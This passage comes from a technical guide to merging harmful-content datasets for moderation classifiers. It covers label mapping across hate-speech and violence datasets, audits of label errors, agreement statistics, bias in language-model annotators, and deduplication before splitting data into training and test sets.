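| LLaVA | 87% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 68% |

Mapping both datasets to "violence" would train a classifier on two thresholds, a low one for schools and a high one for protests. The classifier might then learn to flag a shove in a school corridor but ignore the same shove in a protest crowd.

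In the reverse test, the models applied the bullying rule and flagged 87% to 96% of protest images with a violence score of at least 0.6. These figures suggest that the bullying rule was broader in practice, although *VModA* describes it as the more specialised one. The rule's wording may be the reason, since the phrase about schools could apply to the whole list or only to "aggressive behavior". The test is limited because frames from 15 videos resemble one another, and a set with no harmless frames can't show how many false alarms each rule causes.

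### How to build a label mapping

The procedure takes more reading than programming:

1. Write the corpus's own definition of each label, and decide the borderline cases before looking at any source.
2. Read the guidelines that each source's annotators used. They are often unpublished. Khurana and colleagues could use them for only one of their six datasets and relied on the definitions in the papers for the rest. It is worth asking the creators for a copy.
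3. For each source label, list the cases it includes, the cases it excludes and the cases the guidelines don't mention. Treat the unmentioned cases as unknown, because each annotator probably decided them alone.
4. Mark each source label as exact, broader, narrower or absent compared with the corpus label.
5. Keep the original label in the provenance record, and store the mapping in a separate file with a version number. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can then change one line and rebuild the corpus.
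6. Relabel a sample from each source under the corpus's definition, and revise the mapping if the results don't fit.

The fourth step determines which items the builder can convert without looking at them again:

| Source's harmful label, compared with the corpus label | Its harmful items | Its harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Convert | Convert |
| Narrower, such as "sexist" for "hate" | Convert | Relabel; some may be hateful in another way |
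| Broader, such as "offensive" for "hate" | Relabel; many may not be hateful | Convert |
| Absent, such as "spam" | Leave out or keep under their own label | Judge separately |

Builders tend to overlook the negative examples in sources with narrower definitions. In a dataset about sexism, a racist tweet with nothing sexist in it correctly gets the label "not sexist". If the builder converts "not sexist" to "not hate", the racist tweet becomes an example of harmless speech. Adding more sexism datasets converted this way adds more of these errors.

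Labels with no equivalent in the shared set are easier to deal with. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses the Founta tweets but leaves out those labelled "spam". This is reasonable because the spam label doesn't show whether a tweet is hateful. Leaving out the spam raises the hateful share from 5.0% to 5.8%.

A mapping can also look exact even when the dataset contains hardly any examples of what its definition covers. Khurana and colleagues searched Talat and Hovy's training tweets for the word "black" and found it in only 64, and annotators had labelled 11 of those as racist. A word search misses tweets that use other terms, but it takes minutes and gives an early warning of this problem.

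The people who relabel the sample should not see the original labels, which would influence them. They don't need to relabel many items. Suppose they check 200 random tweets labelled "offensive" and find that 20 meet the corpus's definition of hate. The estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the source has 19,190 offensive tweets, roughly 1,100 to 2,700 of them are hateful under the new definition, and the builder can decide whether finding them is worth the effort. People also make mistakes when they relabel, so at least two people should judge each item.

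### One dataset, three base rates

The Davidson dataset shows how much one line of a mapping can matter. It has 24,783 tweets in the count by Piot and colleagues. With the percentages that Khurana and colleagues give, that makes about 1,430 tweets labelled hate speech, 19,190 labelled offensive and 4,163 labelled neither. A builder who wants only "hate" and "not hate" has three options for the offensive tweets:

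| Treatment of "offensive" | Hate | Not hate | Base rate of hate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convert to "not hate" | 1,430 | 23,353 | 5.8% |
| Leave out | 1,430 | 4,163 | 25.6% |
| Convert to "hate" | 20,620 | 4,163 | 83.2% |

Of the items labelled "hate" after the last conversion, the original annotators had marked only 7% as hate speech. They had a separate option for hate speech but did not choose it for the other 93%.

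The effect persists when the builder adds a second source. Measuring Hate Speech has 39,565 comments, about 10,366 of them hateful. Adding the Davidson tweets gives a corpus that is 18% hateful if the builder maps "offensive" to "not hate" and 48% hateful if the builder maps it to "hate". In the second version, 62% of the hateful class is tweets that annotators called offensive but not hateful. A classifier trained on this version will mostly learn to detect swearing. It can also gain accuracy by recognising tweets, since 83% of the Davidson tweets are labelled "hate", compared with 26% of the Measuring Hate Speech comments.

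Leaving out the offensive tweets removes the hardest examples. The classifier then trains on hateful tweets and mostly polite ones, so it doesn't learn to tell hatred from ordinary vulgarity.

Converting "offensive" to "not hate" fits most definitions of hate speech best, but any hateful tweets that the annotators labelled "offensive" are then mislabelled as "not hate". It is therefore worth relabelling a sample and, if the corpus allows three labels, keeping "offensive" separate.

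### MetaHate and a merger of sixteen datasets

Piot and colleagues reviewed more than 60 datasets and combined 36 of them into MetaHate, a collection of English social media posts. They removed duplicates, which reduced the 1,667,496 source entries to 1,226,202 comments. Each comment has one of two labels, and 253,145 (20.64%) are labelled as hate. The team chose two labels because about half of the sources already had only two, and because merging detailed labels is much easier than splitting a yes-or-no label into finer ones.

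Piot and colleagues distinguish hate speech from merely offensive language, and they write that they did not consider offensive content as hate when choosing sources. But the labels in nine of their sources mainly cover something else, such as offensive language, toxicity, personal attacks, bullying or aggression. Those nine supplied about 570,000 entries, a third of the total before the team removed duplicates. One of them, OLID, labels tweets only as offensive or not. The team included it because they found its definition of "offensive" similar to their definition of hate speech, although OLID also counts untargeted swearing as offensive.

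Another third of the entries, 560,385, came from a single source that had merged 18 datasets. Piot and colleagues point out that this source gives few details of how its creators made it. The labels on those comments had already been mapped once before MetaHate's team mapped them again. The *MetaHate* paper lists each source's original labels but doesn't show how each one was converted, so readers can't tell whether "appropriation" in the Slur Corpus became hate, or whether "obscene" Wikipedia comments did.

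Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, trained classifiers on MetaHate and suspect that a small but significant proportion of its labels are wrong, particularly for political or subjective posts. Some of these may be annotator errors, while others may follow the source dataset's rules but conflict with MetaHate's definition. Nobody can tell which is which without the original labels.

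Two labels also hide differences among harmless comments. Measuring Hate Speech places each comment on a scale, with hateful comments above about 0.5 and supportive or counter-hate comments below −1. If everything below 0.5 is labelled "no hate", a reply defending a minority gets the same label as a remark about the weather. Keeping the two apart would have been useful for training, because replies that condemn hatred often repeat its vocabulary and classifiers easily mistake them for hate speech.

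*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) merged sixteen datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese under the labels Hate and Neutral. Three of them, including Davidson's, had separate labels for hate and offensive language, and the paper converted both to Hate. It did the same with implicit and explicit abuse in a fourth dataset, AbusEval. The other twelve already had two labels, but these didn't always concern hate in general. For example, one of the twelve datasets is about sexism.

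After the conversion, the hateful share ranges from 6% in a Chilean dataset to 83% in Davidson's. Unlike many teams, Dang and colleagues state which labels they merged. They also warn that the merger is a simplification and may make recall look higher than it is on datasets whose harmful class originally covered more than hate.

An invented classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it flags 90% of the offensive tweets in the Davidson dataset, because they contain obvious swear words, but only half of the hateful ones:

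recall after merging = (0.5 × 1,430 + 0.9 × 19,190) / 20,620 = 87%

The published figure for "hate" would be 87%, even though the classifier misses half of the tweets that the annotators considered hateful. Reporting recall for each original label would reveal the problem, and requires no new annotation if the corpus has kept those labels.

### Alternatives to a single harmful label

Merging everything into two labels produces one large training set, works with any classifier and gives an operator a single score to act on. However, the merged labels no longer show why somebody judged an item harmful. That may be acceptable for a first filter that sends doubtful posts to human reviewers, but it is a poor basis for automatic removal, where a platform has to say which rule a post broke.

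#### Finer categories and hierarchies

One alternative is to keep many categories. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a unified moderation dataset with 236,738 items in 49 categories. Users can later merge categories to fit their own definitions, but the average category has about 4,800 items, and rare ones probably have far fewer.

A hierarchy makes better use of small categories, because an example of a narrow label also counts as an example of every broader label above it. *Improving Hate Speech Classification with Cross-Taxonomy Dataset Integration* (Fillies and Paschke, 2025) builds a hierarchy from the labels of Dynamically Generated Hate Speech and a second dataset with ten kinds of target. Each position in a list of ones and zeros represents a label. With the labels "target of hate", "physical attributes", "skin colour", "people of colour" and "Black", ordered from broadest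 to narrowest, hatred of Black people is [1,1,1,1,1] and hatred of people of colour in general is [1,1,1,1,0].

The team ran into several problems while mapping the labels. The documentation of one dataset left out labels that appeared in its files, such as "non.white". "LGBT+" covers both sexual orientation and gender identity, so the team classed it as a movement instead of placing it under either. They dropped "other". They also mistakenly placed "Black" beside "people of colour" instead of beneath it, and noticed only when they tested a trained classifier on the second dataset. Comparing a classifier's predictions with a new source's labels is a useful check on any mapping, because a label on which the two consistently disagree may be in the wrong place.

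Fillies and Paschke used the same classifier to fill in labels that the second dataset's annotators were never asked about. This gives every item a complete set of labels, but some of those labels are the classifier's guesses. Anyone who builds a corpus this way needs to mark which labels came from people.

#### Separate outputs for each dataset

A builder can also avoid mapping by giving the classifier one output for each source. The outputs share most of the model, but the loss for each item depends only on the output for its source and its original label.

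With separate outputs, a racist tweet labelled "not sexist" affects only the output for sexism, where the label is correct. Each definition is kept, including its exclusions, and the shared part of the model still learns from all the data. Fillies and Paschke describe earlier work by Omrani and colleagues that goes further by treating each label as a separate task.

A classifier with a separate output for each source dataset postpones the mapping until somebody uses it. If a new post gets a high score from the HateXplain output and a low one from the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech output, the operator has to decide which to follow. The operator at least knows what the classifier is for, which the corpus's builder may not. Each output can also pick up peculiarities of its source, such as a slur used often in the searches that collected its posts.

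#### Instructions that keep the original labels

A language model can be given the definition along with the item. During training, the builder puts a source's rules in the instruction and the original label in the answer, so the same post about men can correctly be labelled "hate" under one instruction and "not hate" under another. Shieldstral, a Mistral AI classifier, suits this method because it answers a question about each item. After training, an operator can write a new rule without retraining the model.

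This preserves the labels and the reasons for them, if the builder has the guidelines. If the instruction contains only a dataset's name, the model may learn that dataset's labelling patterns without connecting them to any rule, and giving it a new rule will then help little. Models that read long instructions also cost more to run than small classifiers, and they may not apply a rule as its author intended, as the protest images flagged under the bullying rule suggest. An operator needs a test set for each new rule, including items that fall just inside and just outside it.

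#### Checklists of yes-or-no questions

xList-Hate breaks hate speech down into ten questions that a language model answers separately. They cover whether the text:

- targets a protected group
- is hostile towards it
- uses a slur
- dehumanises or vilifies people
- blames a group for society's problems
- calls for discrimination or exclusion
- threatens or wishes harm
- encourages violence
- expresses the speaker's own view rather than a quotation or satire
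- would make a reasonable member of the group feel attacked

Each question comes with a short explanation and a few examples. The model answers each question without access to its other answers, and none of the questions is whether the text is hate speech. If the model refuses to answer or gives no clear yes or no, the program uses whichever of the two words the model gave the higher probability.

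The ten answers form a list of ones and zeros, with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A decision tree, a simple program that checks one answer after another, learns from a dataset's labels which combinations count as hate in that dataset. A builder can keep the same ten answers and train a different tree for each definition, which takes almost no time. A moderator can also trace the tree's decision and see, for example, that a post counted as hate because it contained a slur, the speaker meant it and it dehumanised somebody.

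Getting the answers is slow, because each text needs ten runs of the model. On one graphics card, Girón and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds per text with their smallest model and 2.7 seconds with their largest. At the slower speed, processing MetaHate's 1.2 million comments would take more than five weeks.

The list also limits which definitions a tree can represent. No question asks whether the speaker belongs to the group that a slur targets, so the tree can't learn a rule that allows reclaimed slurs. In one of the team's own examples, a comment labelled "not hate" in Measuring Hate Speech uses a form of a racial slur that is common in everyday African American speech. The checklist classifies it as hate, and Girón and colleagues call the original label a clear mistake. But the sentence reads like slang in which the word means "people", so the annotators may have been right. In another example,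 the checklist correctly recognised a violent song lyric as a quotation, but the tree's confidence that it wasn't hate speech was only 51%.

For most aggregated corpora, a checklist is more practical for comparing sources than for labelling every item. A builder could apply the ten questions to a few hundred items labelled hateful from each source and have people check some of the answers. If nearly all the "hate" in one dataset targets a protected group but only a third of it does in another, the two labels need different entries in the mapping, even if their definitions are similar.

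## Checking how reliable the labels are

Even a perfect label mapping copies every mistake in the source labels into the aggregated corpus, so the builder needs to estimate how often each source's labels are wrong. This takes more than counting how often a second person disagrees with them, because that person may reject a label that is correct by the dataset's rules.

### Errors, unclear rules and reasonable disagreement

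Suppose a dataset's rules define violence as one person trying to injure another. Relabelling its clips could reveal four kinds of problem, each with its own repair:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | Two people hugging, labelled "violence" | Correct the label and check the same annotator's other work |
| Unclear rule | A man threatens somebody with a knife but doesn't use it | Decide the case, rewrite the rule and relabel all similar clips |
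| Reasonable disagreement | A rough tackle that may or may not be meant to hurt | Collect more votes and keep them all |
| Missing context | Two men grappling, with the title "Stunt rehearsal" removed | Restore the context or leave the clip out |

The wrong fix can make labels less consistent. If the labelling rule doesn't cover threats, changing one knife clip from "violence" to "not violence" makes it inconsistent with all the other knife clips.

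The estimated error rate depends heavily on what a team counts as an error. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 reader comments from German newspapers. Each disagreed with the existing label on 16 to 26 comments (18% to 29%), but all four agreed that the label was wrong on only five (5.5%). Each also marked 18 to 45 comments as lacking the context needed to judge them accurately. The five unanimous cases are very probably label errors, but the others could be any of the four problems.

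*Digital Guardians* estimates from those five cases that 78 to 96 of the 1,592 comments in the test set are mislabelled. That range is much too narrow. If the 91 comments were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the error rate would be about 2% to 12%, or roughly 40 to 195 comments.

Unclear rules have a large effect in UCF-Crime, whose test videos have a label for every frame. A shooting could begin when somebody draws a gun or when the gun fires. For *Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision* (2024), three annotators relabelled each test video under a rule that included the lead-up and the aftermath, such as an injured victim. The share of frames labelled anomalous more than doubled, from 7.58% to 16.55%. *Cog-VADU* (2026) also counted causes and aftermath, but its number of anomalous frames rose by only 39%, from 88,263 to 122,757. The two teams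 had similar aims but put the boundaries in different places. Some of the added frames correct errors, because the original annotators had missed parts of the main event in a few videos, while the rest only reflect a new rule.

*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports a 48.7% error rate for a hate-speech dataset, and the same caution applies to this figure. The team judged the posts under its own guidelines, taking into account the speaker's intent and whether a slur was reclaimed or quoted. If the original annotators saw only the text, many of the "errors" come from missing context.

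### Cohen's kappa and rare classes

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two annotators with the agreement expected if each had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one annotator marks a share *a* of the items as harmful and the other marks a share *b*, then

chance agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

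A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here are two invented pairs of annotators, each labelling 100 items:

| | Each marks 50% as harmful | Each marks 5% as harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both choose "harmful" | 45 | 0 |
| Only one chooses "harmful" | 10 | 10 |
| Both choose "harmless" | 45 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
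| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Both pairs of annotators agree on 90% of the items. But the two annotators who each marked 5% of items as harmful never marked the same one, so their labels are useless for identifying harmful items.

*AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful generated images of anthropomorphic characters, reports that two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images but had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.562. Alpha is similar to kappa and can also handle more than two annotators. These figures imply that the annotators called about 5% of the images hateful, and that when one of them did so, the other agreed a little less than 60% of the time. That last percentage is often the most useful to publish, because it measures agreement on the class that a moderator wants to find.

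Kappa depends on the base rate, so a builder can't rank sources by it. Annotators who make the same kinds of mistake will usually get a higher kappa on a dataset that is half hateful than on a random sample of posts. In *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) cite a review of hate-speech datasets that found agreement scores ranging from 0.18 on alpha to 0.982 on kappa. They also inspected random samples from nine datasets by hand and found contradictory labels and posts that nobody could judge without more context.

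A high kappa doesn't prove that labels are correct either. If three annotators see the rehearsal at the railway station without its title, they may all agree on the wrong label, "fight", because they all lack the same information.

### Labels inherited from a larger unit

Many image datasets consist of frames from videos, and each frame gets the label of its video. A pornographic video may open with two clothed people talking, and a violent one may include an empty street. The errors are mostly harmless frames labelled as harmful, since a correctly labelled harmless video contains no harmful frames. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to flag ordinary things, such as sofas and streets, as harmful.

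Mislabelled frames can remain even after some cleaning. For *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022), Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues extracted frames from Pornography-2k, a dataset of 2,000 videos, half of them pornographic. They kept only the middle 80% of each video and took one frame every five seconds, which gave 114,368 frames labelled NSFW. They then trained a classifier on half of the data, ran it on the other half, swapped the halves and repeated the process, and looked at every frame where the classifier and the label disagreed. Of the frames labelled NSFW, 11,150 (9.7%) showed no such content. The true number is probably higher, because the team didn't look at frames where the classifier agreed with a wrong label.

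Hateful videos have the same problem. In *Revealing Temporal Label Noise in Multimodal Hateful Video Classification*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the start and end times that annotators had marked in HateMM. About 33% of the running time of its hateful videos was not hateful. In the English part of MultiHateClip, a dataset of YouTube videos, the figure was about 17%. The paper's conclusion gives a higher figure for HateMM, 58.64%, because it counts segments instead of running time, and the non-hateful segments are much shorter than the hateful ones.

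Yang and colleagues also tested whether cutting the harmless parts out of hateful videos improves a classifier. The average of its F1 scores for the two classes rose from 79.3% with whole videos to 98.6% with trimmed ones. This probably exaggerates the benefit. In the trimmed test, every hateful item was an excerpt and every harmless item was a whole video, so length or a missing opening could reveal the label. The test also left out the harmless parts of hateful videos, which are the parts mislabelled when the whole video is labelled hateful. When the classifier trained on excerpts was tested on whole videos, it detected only 39% of the hateful ones.

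Text can inherit labels too. Each sentence in ToxiGen, a dataset written by a language model, has the label of the prompt that produced it. A model can respond to a hostile prompt with a harmless sentence, so the label can be wrong. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled ToxiGen and four other datasets, describes ToxiGen's toxicity labels as particularly noisy because they come from the prompts.

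The simplest fix is to keep each label on the unit that people judged, such as the whole video. A builder who needs labels for frames or short clips can use start and end times if the source provides them, and otherwise needs new annotations. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) left UCF-Crime and XD-Violence out of a combined violence dataset because their video-level labels were incompatible with clip-level labels.

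### Checking only the labels that a model disputes

A cheap way to find label errors is to run a model over a dataset and have people review the items on which it disagrees with the label. *VModA*, the study that judged images against written rules, did this in 2025 for four collections. Three of its authors reviewed the pornography and blood images themselves, to avoid exposing anyone else to them. For the memes, they used four models, and 80 annotators reviewed items on which at least three of the models contradicted the label. An appendix to *VModA* gives the confirmed counts for memes:

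| Collection | Items tested | Disputed and reviewed | Label judged wrong | Share of reviewed items | Share of tested items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pornography test set | 8,595 | 82 | 62 | 76% | 0.7% |
| Blood images | 1,305 | 43 | 30 | 70% | 2.3% |
| Facebook's Hateful Memes | 2,000 | 489 | 356 | 73% | 17.8% |
| HarMeme | 3,544 | 683 | 525 | 77% | 14.8% |

The 82 pornography items were images labelled pornographic that the model classified as normal. The reviewers judged 62 of them to be normal, or at least not pornographic. Some of these were frames taken from pornographic videos, which explains their labels. The reviewers also checked 16 images from a smaller sample that the model had flagged despite their neutral labels. They judged six of these implicitly pornographic because they used ordinary objects to suggest sexual organs. Those six labels are errors only if the dataset's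 rules count innuendo as pornography.

Neither percentage column gives the error rate of a whole dataset. The 76% applies only to images whose labels differed from the model's prediction, and these are much more likely than others to be mislabelled. The 0.7% is based on the assumption that all the other labels are correct, although nobody checked them. A model and an annotator can easily make the same mistake, such as taking red paint for blood.

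A random sample of the undisputed items would fill the gap. Suppose somebody checked 200 of the remaining 8,513 pornography images and found four wrong labels, or 2%. That would suggest about 170 further errors:

(62 + 0.02 × 8,513) / 8,595 = 2.7%

The estimate is nearly four times the 0.7%, even though 98% of the labels in the sample were right.

Another problem with the HarMeme count is that the dataset's labels concern harm in general, but *VModA* judged the memes under Facebook's rule on hateful attacks. Of the 525 labels judged wrong, 267 were "harmful". A meme that spreads a dangerous rumour about COVID-19 could correctly have that label without attacking any group. The other 258 were "not harmful" labels on memes that the reviewers considered hateful, and more of these are probably real errors. For Facebook's memes, 293 of the 356 disputed labels were "not hateful", so correcting them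 would noticeably increase the share of memes labelled hateful. *VModA* also reports that dataset publishers blamed some of the inconsistencies on standards that had changed since the data was collected.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a similar check of HateXplain. A classifier's predictions differed from the labels on 597 of the 1,922 test posts, and two researchers judged 335 of those labels problematic. One problem was an inconsistent boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech", which points to an unclear rule as well as careless labelling. The researchers reviewed posts that an error analysis had already picked out, which may have made them more likely to side with the classifier.

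### Relabelling the same posts under five definitions

In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested whether a different definition makes annotators more consistent. They drew posts from four datasets: two made from Davidson's tweets (one for hate speech and one for offensive language), one of Facebook comments labelled for aggression, and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They made five batches of 200 posts, with equal numbers from each dataset and equal numbers of posts originally labelled harmful and harmless. Paid annotators in the United States judged the batches under definitions of toxic, abusive, offensive and hateful language, and under a broad label covering all four.

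Agreement was low and varied between batches. Even toxicity and the broad label, the definitions with the steadiest agreement, stayed below 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rarity alone caused the low kappa in the 5% example, but it is unlikely to have done so here because the batches were balanced. Labelling a dataset by its original concept didn't reliably improve agreement. Annotators agreed more on the hate-speech tweets when judging them for toxicity than for hate speech.

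The team also trained classifiers on the original labels and scored them against both the old and the new ones. The posts and the classifiers' answers stayed the same:

| Training data | Test posts | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new "hate speech" labels | Accuracy, new broad labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson, hate speech | Davidson, hate speech | 82% | 64% | 76% |
| Davidson, offensive | Facebook comments | 63% | 59% | 84% |

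The classifier trained on hate speech scored 18 percentage points lower when new annotators judged the same tweets for hate speech. The one trained on offensive language scored 21 points higher on Facebook comments under the broad label. New annotators and a new definition can therefore change a test score as much as a better classifier can.

The experiment can't completely separate the effect of changing the definition from the effect of changing the annotators, because different people may have labelled different batches. All the annotators also saw the same examples whatever definition they had, which may have made the five definitions seem more alike than they were. But a builder who combines existing datasets also has to deal with annotators and definitions changing together.

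### How annotators' backgrounds affect labels

Some disagreement between annotators is related to their backgrounds. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated the harm of generated images from 0 to 4. Average ratings for different demographic groups ranged from 0.77 to 1.2 for harm to the rater, and from 1.15 to 1.36 for possible harm to other people, a range about half as wide. Asking about other people may therefore produce more consistent labels, but it may also hide a group's own experience of being targeted.

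Label reliability also depends on the type of content. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) compared crowd raters with experts and found that the crowd's scores tracked severity better for sexual and violent images than for images showing bias. An aggregated corpus will therefore probably need more votes per item for hate than for pornography.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two datasets, one on hate speech and one on toxicity, that record each annotator's votes, age, gender, race, education, sexuality and politics. After filtering, texts in the hate speech dataset have about four votes each on average, and those in the toxicity dataset about six. With only four votes, a text attacking a small minority may have no vote from anyone in that minority, or just one that the other annotators outvote. The votes can show differences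 between groups across thousands of texts, but rarely for a single text.

Splitting a labelling question into parts can show where annotators disagree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six annotators marked whether each TikTok comment referred to immigrants and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. If all six agree that a comment refers to immigrants but split three to three on whether the portrayal is negative, they disagree only about the portrayal. A single "anti-immigrant" label would hide this. All six lived in Germany, and political views may affect how people interpret such comments, according to the study.

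Some labels are wrong whatever the annotator's background. For example, if the rules count threats against a religious group as hate, an annotator who misses an explicit threat has made an error. Keeping each annotator's vote is most useful where the rules require a judgement, such as whether a joke is demeaning.

### Using language models as annotators

Language models are cheap and can work through disturbing material without breaks, so builders increasingly use them to label posts or check existing labels. But they can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared models with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" and 51% of those that used words like "you" four or more times. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The model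 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

Replies use "you" more often than comments that start a discussion. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to the model's labels, but fell slightly according to the crowd's. If a builder used the model to label a source of replies and a source of standalone posts, the replies would look more toxic than they are. Showing the model the comment being answered, which is the usual fix for missing context, made the false rise larger.

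Agreement scores don't reveal this kind of bias. On a smaller sample, with each model flagging as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku had a kappa of 0.31 with the crowd and Gemma, an open model, had 0.26. Yet toxicity rose with reply depth in Haiku's labels, while in Gemma's it fell slightly, as it did in the crowd's. Haiku was also very consistent, with only 2.4% of its flags changing when Yue reran it on the same comments.

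Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. Dang and colleagues had four open models label 240,647 web texts. Accepting "hate" when at least two models chose it gave 4,717 hateful texts. The researchers also trained a small program on human labels to learn when to rely on each model, and it labelled only 3,122 texts hateful. Training on the program's labels worked better than training on the voting labels. Adding the program's labels to human labels raised the F1 of a small classifier from 54.8% to 65.4%, but raised that of a much larger one only from 76.1% to 76.7%.

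Model labels are therefore more useful for training than for testing, where a classifier that shares the model's bias would look better than it is. Yue recommends having people label a sample whose selection probabilities are known, then using their labels to correct an estimate based on the model's labels. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. A model can also help find obvious mistakes. In *Digital Guardians*, GPT-4o gave the same answer as the annotators on the comments where all four annotators agreed, though those are also the easiest comments.

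### What label errors do to a corpus and a test score

Once a builder has an error rate for each source, the rate for the whole corpus is a weighted sum:

corpus error rate = sum over sources of (source's share of the items × source's error rate)

In this invented corpus, the smallest source contributes almost as many errors as the largest:

| Source | Items | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
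| Tweets | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 |
| Memes | 10,000 | 12% | 1,200 |
| Video frames | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Whole corpus | 55,000 | 6.2% | 3,400 |

Adding another 45,000 tweets with the same 3% error rate would reduce the error rate for the whole corpus to about 4.8%, but one frame in five would still be mislabelled. Builders should therefore publish the error rate for each source alongside the overall rate. If training draws equally from every source, each source's error rate counts equally, and about 11.7% of the labels the classifier trains on are wrong.

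Errors in the test labels also distort scores. Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer for 95% of items, and 10% of the binary test labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes. It gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

If 10% of the labels in a two-class test set were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would score only 90%. A classifier that is really 90% accurate would score 82%, and a five-point gap in true accuracy between two imperfect classifiers would shrink to four points.

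Independence is a strong assumption, because a classifier trained on labels with the same errors as the test labels may learn to reproduce them. A classifier that reproduced every test label, including the wrong ones, would score 100% on this test but be right only 90% of the time. This is a particular risk with inherited labels, because frames without nudity from pornographic videos tend to look alike.

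Label errors distort rare classes more than common ones. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful and 10% of the labels in each class are reversed, the "hateful" class will contain 45 hateful posts and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of it will be wrong. Measured against these labels, a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of only 32%. Real errors rarely fall evenly on both classes, so a dataset builder needs a separate error rate for each.

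### An audit plan

For five sources with two classes each, collecting three votes on 200 items per class takes 6,000 judgements. At a minute each, that is 100 hours of work, much less than relabelling the whole corpus would take.

1. **Draw a random sample from each class of each source.** If none of the 200 labels in a sample is wrong, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. Take frames or clips from as many different videos as possible, since those from one video tend to share the same error.
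2. **Apply the source's own rules first.** This measures label error. Then have people judge the items under the corpus's definition, which tests the label mapping.
3. **Relabel blind.** Hide the original label, the source's name and any model's score, and mix the classes. For *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), annotators sorted all 950 abnormal videos in UCF-Crime into 14 categories, including "normal", without being told that every video was supposed to be abnormal.
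4. **Get at least three independent votes per item.** Let annotators also answer "the rules don't cover this" or "not enough context". For hate, include people from the groups that the posts attack. Limit exposure, as *VModA* did by allowing each annotator no more than 50 images per dataset. At that limit, three votes on 200 images require 12 people.
5. **Sort the disagreements before changing anything.** Treat a unanimous vote against the original label as a probable error, and ask the annotators for their reasons in the other cases. Then apply the repair that fits the problem.
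6. **Calculate the error rate for each source and class.** Decide before the audit what rate would lead to relabelling or rejecting a class. Correcting only the sampled items would leave the rest of the class as it was, so a high rate calls for relabelling the whole class. The test set deserves a stricter limit than the training set.
7. **Keep every vote.** Add the individual votes to the provenance record under anonymous annotator numbers, with the reasons and the version of the rules. Mark labels from models as such, and never count them as human votes.

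## Joining the files without duplicates or source shortcuts

Once the labels are reliable, the builder can combine the sources and split the data into training and test sets. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because they usually raise the test score. A classifier can memorize a clip that appears in both sets, or learn that clips from one source are nearly always violent.

Doing the work in this order prevents many of these mistakes:

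1. Convert all files to the same format, and keep the originals.
2. Look for exact and near copies across all the sources.
3. Settle the label of any item whose copies have different labels.
4. Group related items, such as frames from one video.
5. Assign whole groups to the training set or the test set.
6. Only then duplicate rare examples, calculate weights or train a model.

### Standardising the files

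*Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes a typical set-up for video, which combines RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations with SCVD, a dataset of security-camera footage. Software takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and resizes them to 224 × 224 pixels. The team left out SCVD's "weaponized" class so that all three datasets would have the same two labels, "normal" and "violence". A single list covers all 6,105 clips.

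Sixteen frames from a five-second clip are about a third of a second apart. In a one-minute video they would be almost four seconds apart, and a punch could easily fall between two of them. Long videos therefore need to be cut into clips first, and each clip needs its own label.

The builder should convert all text to the same character encoding and replace usernames and links with the same placeholders in every source. If only one source uses a placeholder such as "@USER", that word will identify the source. The builder should keep punctuation and emoji, since they can change the meaning of a post.

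### Finding exact and near copies

A cryptographic fingerprint finds identical files and texts. Near copies, such as a compressed video or a cropped meme, need a comparison that tolerates small changes. One method uses a model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The builder picks a threshold by looking at pairs across a range of scores. Footage of two different assaults from the same camera may score almost as high as two copies of the same footage, so a person should check pairs near the threshold.

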